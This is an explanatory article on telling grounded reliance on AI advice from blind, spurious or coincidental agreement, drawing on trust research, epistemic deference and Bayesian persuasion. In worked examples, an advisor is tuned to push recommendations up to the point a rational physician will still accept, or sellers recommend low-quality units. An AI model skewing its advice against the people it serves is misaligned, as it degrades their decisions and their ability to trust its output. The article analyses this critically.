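# Whether users follow AI advice for the right reasons, and how interaction logs can show it

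## What does it mean to follow AI advice for the right reasons?

An AI advisory system (the advisor) recommends an action to a person (the receiver), who makes the final choice. Doctors, loan officers and programmers all work with such systems. The systems typically keep a log of what the advisor recommended and what the receiver then did. Developers and regulators would like to learn from these logs whether people follow the advice for good reasons. This is difficult because a log records that someone accepted a recommendation, but usually not why.

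In medicine, for example, Nolla Health is running a pilot in Utah with a system that chooses acne treatments for adults from preapproved options, using facial images and structured clinical data. For the first 100 patients, a licensed physician reviews and approves each prescription before it reaches the patient, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The company reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, and presents this as a sign of strong clinical performance.

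### Four histories behind one click

If the system recommends a retinoid cream and one of the reviewing physicians clicks "approve", the log records the recommendation, the approval and the time. Very different events could produce the same entry.

The physician may have looked at the photographs, checked the chart for pregnancy (doctors generally avoid retinoids during pregnancy), and approved a cream they would not have thought of first. If the chart had shown a pregnancy, they would have refused. This is grounded reliance, which means following advice because of evidence that it is good, so that different evidence would have changed the response.

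Blind acceptance means following advice whatever its quality, without evidence for trusting it. For example, a physician working late with thirty prescriptions waiting might approve them all unread, knowing nothing about how well the AI system performs.

A physician might also read the recommendation but accept it because the prose is fluent or because the software has already highlighted the "approve" button. Spurious acceptance is following advice because of cues like these, which are unrelated to its quality. If the same cream had been recommended in a clumsy sentence with no button highlighted, the physician would have chosen something else.

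Finally, the physician may have decided on a retinoid based on the photographs before reading the recommendation. This is coincidental agreement, in which the receiver chooses the recommended action for their own reasons. The advice had no influence, where influence is the difference between the final choice and the one the receiver would have made without the advice.

What distinguishes these histories is what the physician would have done in circumstances that never arose.

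| History | Had the advice been worse | Had the same advice come in other wording or layout | Had there been no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded reliance | Refuses, if the available evidence exposes the fault | Accepts | May well choose differently |
| Blind acceptance | Accepts | Accepts | May well choose differently |
| Spurious acceptance | Accepts while the cue remains | May refuse | May well choose differently |
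| Coincidental agreement | Keeps to their own choice, now against the advice | Makes the same choice | Makes the same choice |

No single column distinguishes all four cases. If the advice were worse, a physician who accepts it blindly would still follow it, but one who relies on good evidence and one who had already decided would both reject it. Those two can be told apart only by removing the advice. Blind and spurious acceptance differ only when the presentation changes.

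Research on trust has used the same kind of definition. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) call a person's trust in a system warranted if the system's actual ability to do its job causes that trust, so that changing the ability would, at least in theory, change the trust. Their example is a polished interface, which often accompanies an accurate model because well-funded projects tend to produce both. Someone who trusts the system because of its interface would still trust it if the model got worse, so their trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent and never fails them. They propose measuring trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. Someone who has only a log of ordinary use cannot run this experiment and must look for other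 signs.

Real decisions also don't always fit one of the four pure cases. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive-care clinicians treat recorded cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, with advice from an AI model. Each recommendation combined one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of a drug that raises blood pressure. Some clinicians ignored the advice throughout, some accepted or overrode it as a whole, and some accepted part of it in every decision. Others negotiated, following one element while adjusting or delaying another. A log that records only "accepted" or "rejected" would have to count a negotiated decision as one or the other.

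### Trust, reliance and agreement

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats trust as an attitude towards a system and reliance as observable behaviour, though everyday speech conflates them. Either can occur without the other. A person may think highly of a system because it tends to share their opinions, without having assessed its advice, and an employee may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. In the sepsis study, explanations generally raised the clinicians' confidence in the AI but did not appear to change how often their decisions matched its recommendations.

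Agreement requires less than either, since the final choice only has to match the recommendation. Suppose a person's first judgment, the advice, and the final decision are all correct. Raees and Papangelis note that one common way of scoring experiments counts this as appropriate reliance, while a newer one excludes it because the person may have kept their own answer. For the same reason, researchers compute a reliance level from cases where the advice differed from the person's first judgment.

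Nolla Health's 96% measures how often the clinicians and the system agreed. If the clinicians chose their treatments before seeing the system's recommendations, the figure suggests that the system reproduces ordinary clinical judgment well, but the clinicians did not rely on the system. If they saw the recommendations first, any mixture of the four histories could have produced the figure.

Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, use the words differently. They adopt a definition on which trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while relaxing one's checks. Trust is then a risky kind of reliance, and they would reserve it for the developers, regulators and hospitals who can answer for the system. The more common usage, which treats trust as an attitude, is better for reading logs because it leaves open whether a trusting person checks. But their paper gives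 a useful warning about agreement. In one study they discuss, radiologists questioned an algorithm's output when it differed from their own reading. When the two matched, nothing prompted a question, and a clinician could become more certain without having learned anything.

### Good outcomes and good reasons

If the patient's skin clears up, that does not by itself show that the physician was right to approve the cream, though much of the experimental literature grades people by outcome in this way. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance, in which following advice is appropriate if the advice proves correct and inappropriate if it proves wrong.

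They find two faults in grading reliance by its outcome. First, nobody can apply the grade until the result is known, and a patient who went to the best doctor in the world but had bad luck would count as having relied inappropriately. Second, identical conduct can receive different grades. If two loan applications contain the same information and receive the same recommendation, but one borrower repays and the other defaults, a loan officer who treated both alike would have relied appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other.

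Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which following advice is appropriate if there was reason beforehand to expect the advisor to do better than the person receiving it. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an advisor is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure of the answer, following the advisor is sensible, even if this turns out to be the one case in 100,000 that the advisor gets wrong.

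All four of the physician's histories get the same outcome grade because they share a prescription and a result. Strategy grading does better, but it can also miss the cause of a decision. A physician who follows an excellent advisor because of its attractive layout matches a sensible strategy only by luck. If the advisor got worse but kept its layout, the physician would keep approving its advice.

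A receiver need not check every recommendation, because past performance can by itself be a reason to defer, as Fok and Weld allow. Jacovi and colleagues likewise hold that trust can be warranted by the system's reasoning, when the user understands it and finds it sound, or by the system's behaviour. A patient might similarly trust a doctor who cites respectable studies, or one with a long history of correct diagnoses. So a physician who approves prescriptions without reading them may still have good reasons, provided they know of the system's solid record in comparable cases and would stop if that record worsened.

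This complicates the first column of the table, because "worse advice" can mean a fault in one recommendation or a decline in the advisor generally. Someone who defers because of the advisor's good record will accept a single bad prescription, just as someone who follows advice blindly would. The two would respond differently only to bad news about the record. A seeded error, a known mistake that a tester places in the advice to see whether the receiver catches it, can therefore establish that someone did not check, but it takes further evidence to establish that not checking was unreasonable.

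However, a receiver who always defers to an advisor because of its track record will be exactly as accurate as the advisor alone. To do better, the receiver needs some idea of when the advisor errs. In Fok and Weld's example, experienced photographers leave automatic exposure on most of the time but override it in snow. Deferring might one day be reasonable for the Utah physicians as receivers of advice, but a reviewer who defers catches no errors, and the pilot presumably begins with a reviewer in order to catch them.

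The record also has to cover the case at hand. Hanhart and Zohar point out that an algorithm's errors tend to affect whole groups of patients at once. They cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system already deployed in hundreds of American hospitals when outside researchers found that it missed 67% of septic patients. They also describe a randomised study in which a standard model improved clinicians' accuracy, but a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 percentage points from their baseline. They conclude that regulatory clearance, hospital adoption and published performance, even together, do not justify relying on the output for an individual patient. That seems too strong, because a success rate in a population is evidence about a patient from that population unless something sets the patient apart. But the cases do show how often something might set a patient apart, and how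 little the receiver of the advice may know about it.

### Should advice replace one's own reasons?

The physician may still have their own opinion when the record is good and covers the case. Philosophers have long argued over what a layperson should do with such an opinion when an expert disagrees. According to preemptionism, the expert's verdict replaces the layperson's own reasons. On the total evidence view, the verdict is one more reason, perhaps a very strong one, to weigh with the rest.

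Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, extends the dispute to AI systems. The main case for preemption is the track-record argument. For example, suppose that questions have two possible answers, an advisor is right 95% of the time, a receiver is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 32% of cases, and the advisor will be right in 89% of those disagreements. A receiver who always follows the advice will be right 95% of the time, while one who sides with their own opinion in a random half of the disagreements will be right 82.5% of the time. Following the advice in only some disagreements therefore lowers accuracy, unless the receiver has some discrimination, the ability to tell when the advisor is wrong.

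Lange accepts the appeal of this and rejects the conclusion, for three reasons that critics had already raised about human experts and that Lange thinks bite harder with AI:

- Authorities make mistakes and can lack information that the layperson has. A system's impressive statistics encourage users to assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account.
- People can find themselves deferring to a bad authority without noticing. A human expert may hesitate or contradict themselves, whereas many AI systems give no comparable sign of trouble, and they may also shape what else the user gets to see.
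- A person who discards their own reasons needs something to put in their place. An opaque system may supply only a verdict, which leaves a doctor with a diagnosis and no understanding of it.

Lange instead proposes that users defer to the system by default, but withhold or revisit that deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, if the system shows evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Lange adds that staying engaged enough to notice these exceptions also keeps users' own skills from declining. In a later paper, *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare* (2026), Lange argues that users should weigh advice in proportion to the system's demonstrated reliability, and that preemption is especially inappropriate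 in therapy, which aims to develop the patient's own self-knowledge and critical reflection.

The best reply, from Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority*, is that adding your own reasons to an authority's verdict can count the same evidence twice. A pupil called Sara learns that, according to Einstein, it is not true that two events are either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein already took such experience into account. If Sara adds hers to his verdict, she will end up at least slightly away from a judgment she recognises as better than her own, because she will have counted the same evidence twice or weighed it less well than he did. She still has her own reasons, but she can no longer use them once she has his verdict.

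Grundmann limits the argument to cases where there is no reason to think that the layperson has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is drawing on reasons from outside the field, or that several answers to the same evidence would be equally rational. These limits bring the two positions closer together. Under both, a receiver with new information may use it, and under Lange's rule a receiver with no grounds for an exception should defer. In most cases, followers of either view would produce the same log entry.

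They are most likely to differ on advice that looks plainly wrong on evidence the advisor already had. Jennifer Lackey, a critic of preemption, objects that it gives people no way to reject an authority's obvious falsehoods. Grundmann replies that experts' true statements can also seem absurd to laypeople, so seeming absurd should not count by itself. Reasons from outside the expert's method still count, so a patient in terrible pain may reject a doctor's assurance that there is no pain.

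Whether an AI system can be an authority at all is disputed. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that such systems can have genuine expertise, while Majszak and Sartori (2026), answering another critic in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that a system could be a source of authority without being an expert. For the person receiving advice, it matters more whether Grundmann's conditions hold, which depends largely on what information the advisor had. Einstein presumably knew what Sara knew. The acne system works from images and structured data, so a physician who has heard the patient describe a bad reaction to an earlier cream may well know something missing from that data. A physician who sees only the same images and data has less to add. But physicians are not laypeople either, and unless the system is clearly more reliable than the physician, neither the track-record argument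 nor the argument from double counting applies.

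## When would a rational person follow a recommended action?

Whether a recommendation is worth following depends on how often the advisor would make the same recommendation when it was wrong. Economists have worked out exactly when an idealised receiver would follow a recommendation. This receiver knows the rule the advisor uses to choose recommendations, updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The receiver follows a recommendation only if it meets the obedience constraint, which requires that no other action have a higher expected payoff given what the recommendation reveals. Real people depart from this ideal in systematic ways, but it is a useful standard to compare them with.

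### The obedience constraint

Suppose the receiver does not know the state of the world θ, such as whether a patient would benefit from a treatment, but gives each state a prior probability p(θ). The advisor recommends action a with probability r(a | θ) when the state is θ, and the receiver's payoff from a in that state is u(a, θ). The advisor's rule satisfies the obedience constraint if, for every action a that it recommends and every alternative b,

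Σ p(θ) · r(a | θ) · [u(a, θ) − u(b, θ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all the states.

This follows from Bayes' rule. A receiver who hears "take a" should give state θ the probability p(θ) · r(a | θ) / R(a), where R(a) is the overall probability that the advisor recommends a. Action a is at least as good as b if the payoff from a minus the payoff from b, averaged with these probabilities, is at least zero. R(a) is positive and divides every term, so multiplying through by it gives the inequality above. Bergemann and Morris (2019) point out in *Information Design* that this inequality is linear in the recommendation probabilities, so a designer can find the best obedient rule for a given purpose by linear programming.

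Many advisors send something other than a recommendation, such as a risk score or a paragraph of text. A rule that links states to messages of any kind is a signalling scheme. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, prove that one can replace any such scheme with recommendations that the receiver obeys, without changing what the receiver does in any state. Suppose a physician treats patients whose risk score is 7, 8 or 9 and nobody else, and the advisor now sends "treat" in place of those three scores and "do not treat" in place of the others. Treating was at least as good as not treating at each of the three scores, so the sum in the obedience constraint was at least zero for each. The sum for "treat" is the total of those three sums, so it is also at least zero, and the physician treats the same patients as before.

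The physician does lose information, because a score of 9 is more informative than "treat". This does not affect the choice when there is one receiver, but it can when there are several. In *What it is to Obey*, Whitmeyer (2026) constructs a game in which each of two people has a target action. One does best by choosing their target whatever happens, while the other wants to choose theirs only if the first does. If both know who has which role, they both choose their targets. If they receive only recommendations, neither knows their role, and a second stable outcome appears in which both disobey. Whitmeyer proves that, in games where players are uncertain about the state, recommendations are always enough for the designer only if we assume that the players will settle on the outcome the designer likes best.

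Bare recommendations can also fail with receivers that learn by trial and error. In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that a software agent that learns this way, and can only follow or ignore recommendations, tends to end up ignoring them all because many are bad early in training.

### A worked example

Suppose a treatment helps 30% of patients. A physician scores 1 for a right choice (treating a patient who would benefit, or not treating one who wouldn't) and 0 for a wrong one. With no advice, the physician should treat nobody and will be right 70% of the time.

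The company selling the advisor earns a fee for each treatment. It programs the advisor to recommend treatment for every patient who would benefit and for a fraction q of the rest. In the obedience constraint, patients who would benefit contribute 0.3 × 1 × (1 − 0), and the others contribute 0.7 × q × (0 − 1). The physician therefore follows the recommendation to treat if 0.3 ≥ 0.7q, so q can be as high as 3/7, or about 43%. The recommendation not to treat is always worth following, because the advisor makes it only for patients who would not benefit.

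| q | Patients recommended for treatment | Share of these who benefit | Rational response to "treat" | Physician is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 100% | Follow | 100% |
| 1/4 | 47.5% | 63% | Follow | 82.5% |
| 3/7 | 60% | 50% | Indifferent | 70% |
| 1/2 | 65% | 46% | Refuse | 70% |
| 1 | 100% | 30% | Refuse | 70% |

At the limit, the advisor recommends treatment for 60 of every 100 patients, and 30 of those 60 benefit. A physician who follows all the advice makes the right decision for those 30 and for the 40 left untreated, which is 70 in total. Treating nobody would also be right for 70 patients. The advice has a large influence on the physician, raising the number of treatments from 0 to 60, but it doesn't increase the number of correct decisions.

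The numbers come from Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, in which a prosecutor chooses what investigation to conduct and must report the result honestly. The judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty. Under the prosecutor's best investigation, the judge convicts 60% of them, despite knowing that the prosecutor designed it to maximise convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow explain that the judge ends up indifferent because, if she strictly preferred to convict, the prosecutor could let the investigation incriminate a few more innocent people and she would still convict everyone it incriminated. The company selling the advisor has the same reason to raise q until any further increase would make the physician refuse.

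The quantity 0.3 − 0.7q, which must not fall below zero, is also the physician's gain in accuracy from following the advice. In general, the value of advice to the receiver is the sum of the left-hand sides of the obedience constraints that compare each recommended action with what the receiver would have done unaided. An ideal receiver therefore never loses on average by following obedient advice, and their average gain is the amount by which this sum exceeds zero. A physician would follow every recommendation from a perfect advisor (q = 0) and might well do the same at q = 3/7, where the advice does not improve their accuracy at all.

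How much a person can gain from an advisor built for someone else's purposes depends on the problem. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026), a person guesses the answers to several yes-or-no questions, and the advisor tries to get as many "yes" guesses as possible. If the answers are statistically independent, the person gains nothing over guessing unaided. If they are correlated, the person can gain, but the advice closes at most half the gap between their unaided score and a perfect one, so their expected score never rises by more than 50%. In the paper's most favourable example, which has six questions, it rises by about 26%.

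A receiver can do better when there is a limit on how often they can say yes. In the treatment example, suppose the clinic has room to treat only 40% of its patients, and the company would rather fill those places with patients who benefit. The company then does best by lowering q to 1/7, so that it recommends treatment for exactly 40% of patients, and the physician is right 90% of the time. Su, Kempe and Subramanian prove in *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (2021) that such limits never hurt the receiver when there are two states and two actions, provided that the advisor's interests partly match the receiver's, as the company's do here, and the limit leaves room for every right choice. With three states, they found a case where a tighter limit does hurt the receiver.

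### Private information and differing beliefs

Suppose instead that the physician thinks only 20% of patients would benefit, while the advisor keeps q at 3/7. The constraint fails because 0.2 is less than 0.8 × 3/7, which is about 0.34. Hearing "treat" raises the physician's estimate from 20% to only 37%, so the physician refuses. The advisor would have to lower q to 1/4 for the physician to follow the recommendation.

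The physician may have arrived at 20% by knowing something about the patient. For example, suppose that a clinical sign appears in 35% of the patients who would benefit and 60% of the others, and that the advisor's errors are unrelated to it. The physician's estimate that the patient would benefit falls from 30% to 20% when the sign is present and rises to 41% when it is absent. The physician should refuse a recommendation to treat when the sign is present and follow it otherwise, which makes the physician right 77.5% of the time. Neither the advice nor the sign would have helped alone; even without the sign, 41% is too low to justify treatment. Together they help because the physician can partly distinguish the patients who would benefit from the others, and so refuses the advice where it is more likely to be wrong.

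The gain disappears if the advisor can see the sign too. The company can then set q at 1/4 for patients with the sign and about 70% for those without it, so the physician again treats 60% of patients and is right 70% of the time. If the advisor cannot see the sign and the company wants the physician to follow every recommendation, it must set q at 1/4 for everyone, and the physician is right 82.5% of the time. *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) makes the same distinction using a bank regulator who wants to keep a depositor from withdrawing money. The regulator has the most influence when it knows what the depositor knows, and less when it must get the depositor to reveal it.

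Good private information limits an advisor's influence over the receiver, even when the advisor knows everything the receiver knows. Bergemann and Morris illustrate this with a government that wants a firm to invest. If the firm's private signal is right 60% of the time, it does not restrict the government at all, because the firm would not have acted on that signal alone. As the signal becomes more accurate than that, the government can bring about fewer outcomes, and it loses all influence once the firm knows the state of the world.

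Alternatively, the physician may hold a different belief about the same patients. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) treats this situation. Suppose the true figure is 30% and the advisor uses a q of 0.3. A physician who followed the advisor would be right 79% of the time. One who believes the figure is 20% compares 0.2 with 0.24, refuses, and is right only 70% of the time. The refusal is rational given the belief, but it lowers the physician's accuracy by nine percentage points. A log that recorded only the refusal would not distinguish this physician from one who had seen the sign.

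An outside analyst rarely knows what the receiver had seen, but can still ask whether any information could have justified the decisions. In *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) define a Bayes correlated equilibrium as a joint distribution of states and actions that satisfies the obedience constraint when each action counts as its own recommendation. They show that these are exactly the outcomes rational people could produce if they may have seen signals beyond those the analyst knows about. *The Core of Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) also assumes an analyst who knows people's payoffs but not their information.

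For example, suppose a physician knows that 30% of patients would benefit from a treatment, and treats half of those who would benefit and 40% of those who would not. Of all patients, 15% are then treated and benefit (0.3 × 0.5), while 28% are treated and do not (0.7 × 0.4), so no information could justify this pattern if the physician wants only to be right. If the physician treated 20% of those who would not benefit, the second figure would fall to 14% (0.7 × 0.2) and the pattern would pass the test. Passing shows that good reasons could have produced the decisions, but so could other causes. Analysts can run the same test on recorded choices if they also have data on outcomes.

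### Commitment, cheap talk and track records

So far, the advisor has been committed to a rule that the physician knows. If the company can instead change the recommendation after the advisor has assessed each patient, and can make false recommendations without penalty, its advice is what economists call cheap talk. If the physician believed that q was 3/7 and followed the advice, the company would have reason to recommend treating everyone. Knowing this, the physician learns nothing from the recommendation, still thinks that 30% of patients would benefit, and treats none of them instead of 60%. The physician is no worse off than with an advisor at the limit of 3/7, but loses the benefit of any better rule that the company could have committed to.

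Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication can benefit an advisor's designer more than full commitment, so the 60% is a maximum. They also list settings where commitment is a reasonable approximation, such as drug trials whose designs researchers must register before collecting data. AI advisors seem to fall between full commitment and none. Once trained, a model follows a fixed rule, but the receiver usually cannot inspect that rule, and the developer can replace the model.

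A receiver who is unsure of the advisor's interests may have good reason to refuse honest and correct advice. Ballyk (2025), in *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests*, had people play a game with three actions. The receiver started with action 1 and did not know whether the recommendation came from a well-informed person with the same interests or from a computer that always recommended action 3. The receiver's best strategy was to accept a recommendation of action 2 and reject one of action 3, and most receivers did so in every round. An advisor who knew that action 3 was best should therefore have recommended action 2 to get at least a partial improvement. Only 21% of the human advisors used this strategy in the first round, and 45% did after twenty rounds.

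A record of past accuracy can partly replace commitment. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (Zhang and Li, 2026) models an advisor that is bound to its installed rule only some of the time, and the receiver cannot tell when. In the treatment example, suppose the rule is perfectly honest (q = 0), but the advisor recommends treatment for everyone whenever it is not bound. The physician can still rationally follow the advisor if it is bound at least 4/7 of the time, because then at most 3/7 of the patients who would not benefit get the recommendation.

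The physician does not need to know any of these fractions. In Zhang and Li's model, a trusted certifier publishes a sample of past recommendations with the true state in each case, and the receiver uses it to test the obedience constraint. Here the test is whether at least half the patients recommended for treatment would have benefited. If the true q is 0.2, 68% of them would have, and a sample of a hundred such patients would almost always show a majority. If q is exactly 3/7, the share is 50%, and no finite sample can establish whether the constraint holds. Zhang and Li prove that once a sample passes their test, following the advice is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by behaving differently.

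The proof assumes that the advisor's designer has no influence over the sample and that the advisor keeps working the same way afterwards. If a company could make its advisor more honest while the certifier was watching, the record would be poor evidence. With reputation, the advisor instead builds its record through ordinary business. Zhang and Li cite a model by Best and Quigley in which a long-lived advisor's statements affect its public accuracy record, which in turn affects how much people believe the advisor later. The advisor then has a reason to be accurate as long as its future credibility is worth more than what it could gain by misleading people today.

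### A sales game played at different levels of honesty

*How Far Can an Agent Push?* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) compared purchases with the obedience limit in a competition where programs and people play economic games for points. In the sales game, a seller offers twenty units of high or low quality, one at a time, and the buyer sees the seller's message before deciding whether to buy. Galat and Rizoiu's automated sellers recommended every high-quality unit and a fraction q of the low-quality ones, with q set at random for each game to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Varying the quality of the advice this way is close to the test of trust that Jacovi and colleagues proposed.

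The buyers came from the competition's shared pool of AI agents and humans. Galat and Rizoiu do not report the two groups separately, so their results cannot show how people in particular behave.

If a high-quality unit is worth v to the buyer, a low-quality unit is worth nothing and the price is c, then buying gains v − c or loses c. When a share p of units is of high quality, the buyer should follow recommendations as long as

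q ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × (v/c − 1).

When v is twice the price and p is 30%, the right-hand side is again 3/7. In some games it is 1 or more, so a buyer could rationally follow a seller who recommended everything.

Galat and Rizoiu assigned 7,391 games and based their main tests on 6,425 of them. When the limit allowed sellers to recommend every unit, those who did so sold 80.7% of their stock, compared with 61.3% for honest sellers. That increase is 52% of what fully Bayesian buyers would have produced. When the limit was below 1, recommending every unit lowered sales by 6.7 percentage points.

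The drop in sales is better evidence that buyers responded to the quality of the advice than the increase is. When it is rational to buy every unit, a buyer who follows blindly and one who has already decided to buy everything both behave like an ideal receiver. When buying every unit is not rational, blind followers would have bought more as q rose, so the drop means some buyers responded to the quality of the recommendations. Buyers still responded far less than the theory predicts, since ideal buyers who knew q would have stopped buying altogether.

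But the sellers had made no commitment, so the buyers had to learn q from the units they received. When sellers recommended everything, buyers bought 78% of the time in the first round, but by the sixth round this had fallen to 46%, the same rate as in games with honest sellers. Buyers may also want a larger margin than the theory requires. In three comparisons that Galat and Rizoiu had not planned, recommending everything appeared to reduce sales when it was only just within the limit.

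They also randomly varied the wording in games with text messages. Buyers bought about as much after a bare "Yes" or "No" as after the standard message, and slightly less after more rhetorical messages, though neither difference was statistically clear. These tests were exploratory, but they give no sign that persuasive prose led buyers into spurious acceptance.

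## How should an advisor choose its advice when people follow only some of it?

An ideal receiver follows every recommendation that meets the obedience constraint, so the designer only has to make the advice good enough to meet it. Real people follow only some recommendations, and they often ignore the wrong ones. Advice that would be best for someone who follows all of it can harm someone who follows half, so the designer has to predict what people will do with the advice and, in some cases, have the advisor stay silent.

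### How people depart from the ideal

One simple mistake is to give advice the same weight in every case, regardless of who knows more. Suppose a hospital manager and an advisor each forecast how many beds a ward will need, and their errors are independent. On ordinary days the advisor's typical error (its standard deviation) is 5 beds and the manager's is 10. On days when the manager has heard about something missing from the data, the manager's is 5 and the advisor's is 10. The manager should give the advice 80% of the weight on ordinary days and 20% on the others, for a typical error of about 4.5 beds. A manager who always weights the two forecasts equally has a typical error of about 5.6 beds, which is worse than the 5 beds from using only the better forecast each day. The advice influences this manager every day, but the manager shows no discrimination between days when the advisor's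 forecast is better and days when it is worse.

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) reanalysed an earlier experiment and found that people were poor at telling good advice from bad. Participants predicted how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their pretrial release, then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. In 36% of predictions, the person's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's. In 32% of those cases, people made their estimate worse after seeing the algorithm's.

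People also tend to treat advice as independent evidence when it rests on information they already have, a bias called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one patient in a thousand has a disease, and a physician and an AI system each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of the others. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83%. But if the system reads the same X-ray as the physician and merely repeats the physician's conclusion, the probability stays at 6.5%. A physician who treats the second flag as independent evidence will wrongly put it at 83%.

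Whether advice helps someone with this bias depends on the overlap, which Amin and colleagues define as the share of the advisor's information that the receiver already has. Suppose a physician averages ten independent clues of equal quality, and the advisor averages five, four of which the physician has already used. If each clue has an error variance of 1, the physician's unaided estimate has a variance of 0.100. Using the one new clue correctly would lower this to 0.091, but counting the four shared clues twice raises it to 0.102, so the advice does slight harm. With the same 80% overlap and the same double counting, an advisor that used ten clues would lower the variance to 0.090 and would help.

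In their model, advice always helps when the overlap is low. When the overlap is intermediate, weak advisors do harm and stronger ones help. When it is high, either the person or the AI system should decide alone.

A third departure concerns what people want rather than what they believe. Going against a recommendation can feel risky, because a mistake may then bring an audit or public blame. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this as an extra loss for errors that contradict the advice. Suppose a judge's loss is 1 for jailing a defendant who would have behaved well and 4 for releasing one who goes on to offend. The judge should then release anyone whose risk is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the algorithm recommends jail, and releasing a defendant who then offends would add a further loss of 5, the limit falls to 1/(1 + 4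 + 5), or 10%. Even after taking the recommendation into account, the judge might put a defendant's risk at 15% and still jail them. A log would record this as agreement, although the judge's own assessment of the evidence favoured release.

Finally, people may investigate less once they have advice. Suppose the physician in the earlier treatment example (where 30% of patients would benefit and a right choice scores 1) can order a test that reveals the answer but deducts 0.25 from the score. Without advice, testing is worthwhile because it raises accuracy from 70% to 100%. Now suppose an advisor sorts the patients into two equal groups, in which 20% and 40% would benefit. Testing is no longer worthwhile in the first group, so the physician neither tests nor treats those patients and is right about 80% of them. Overall accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. The patients are not better off, but the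 physician is, because avoiding the deductions for testing outweighs the loss of accuracy.

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that advice cannot lower the average quality of decisions in this way when there are only two possible states and the cost of investigating depends on how much uncertainty it removes. The test above has a fixed price, so their proof does not cover it. With three states, advice can do harm even under the same assumption about costs. Their example is a treatment that is mildly useful to 30% of patients, harmful to 60% and very valuable to 10%. Advice can make the physician sure enough to stop investigating when further investigation would have improved the final choice.

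### The best advice under partial compliance

A designer could try to correct each of these departures, or accept that people follow only some advice and choose what to recommend accordingly. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) take the second approach in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*. Their model describes a series of decisions in which each action brings an immediate reward and affects the situation the person faces next. It does not specify why people deviate from the advice.

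The person has a baseline policy, which is what they would do in each situation without advice. The advisor has a recommendation policy. At each step the person follows the recommendation with probability θ and otherwise keeps to the baseline, so their actual behaviour is the mixture

θ × (recommended policy) + (1 − θ) × (baseline policy).

The advisor should choose the recommendations that make this mixture perform best. Let b(s) be the baseline action in situation s, and let Q(s, a) be the immediate reward from action a plus the discounted value of whatever situation follows. The value of situation s is then

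V(s) = θ · max Q(s, a) + (1 − θ) · Q(s, b(s)),

where the maximum is over the actions that the advisor could recommend. This looks like the standard equation for planning a series of decisions, but the value of each later situation already allows for the chance that the person will ignore the advice there.

Suppose a doctor sees a patient twice. At the first visit the doctor chooses between a standard drug and a new one, and at the second visit chooses whether to lower the dose. The standard drug is worth 80 points at either dose. The new drug is worth 90 points if the doctor lowers the dose and 20 points otherwise. Without advice, the doctor prescribes the standard drug and never lowers doses, which does no harm because the patient is not on the new drug.

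Under full compliance, the best advice is the new drug followed by a lower dose. Under partial compliance, a patient on the new drug gets the lower dose at the second visit with probability θ, so the new drug is worth an average of 90θ + 20(1 − θ), or 20 + 70θ, points. This exceeds the standard drug's 80 points only if θ is above 6/7, or about 86%. Below that, the advisor should recommend the standard drug.

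| θ | Average score if the advisor recommends the new drug | Average score if it recommends the standard drug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 69.4 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 67.5 | 80 |
| 0.75 | 74.4 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 82.7 | 80 |
| 1 | 90 | 80 |

A doctor who follows half the advice does worse than one who follows all or none of it, because the advice leads patients into a situation that the doctor's habits handle badly. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the loss from ignoring θ, the share of advice that people follow, can be arbitrarily large. An advisor that allows for θ never does worse than the baseline on average, because it can always recommend the baseline.

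The best advice does not depend on θ when decisions do not affect one another. If patients arrive separately and each needs a single choice, for example, the advisor should recommend the best action for each. The loss from advice designed for full compliance also depends on the person's habits. In a simulated treatment problem, such advice lost up to 6.5% of the achievable return when the person's habit was always to give a low dose, and almost nothing when it was always to give a high dose. In a simulated machine-repair problem where the operator's habit was never to repair anything, the loss was up to 13.3%.

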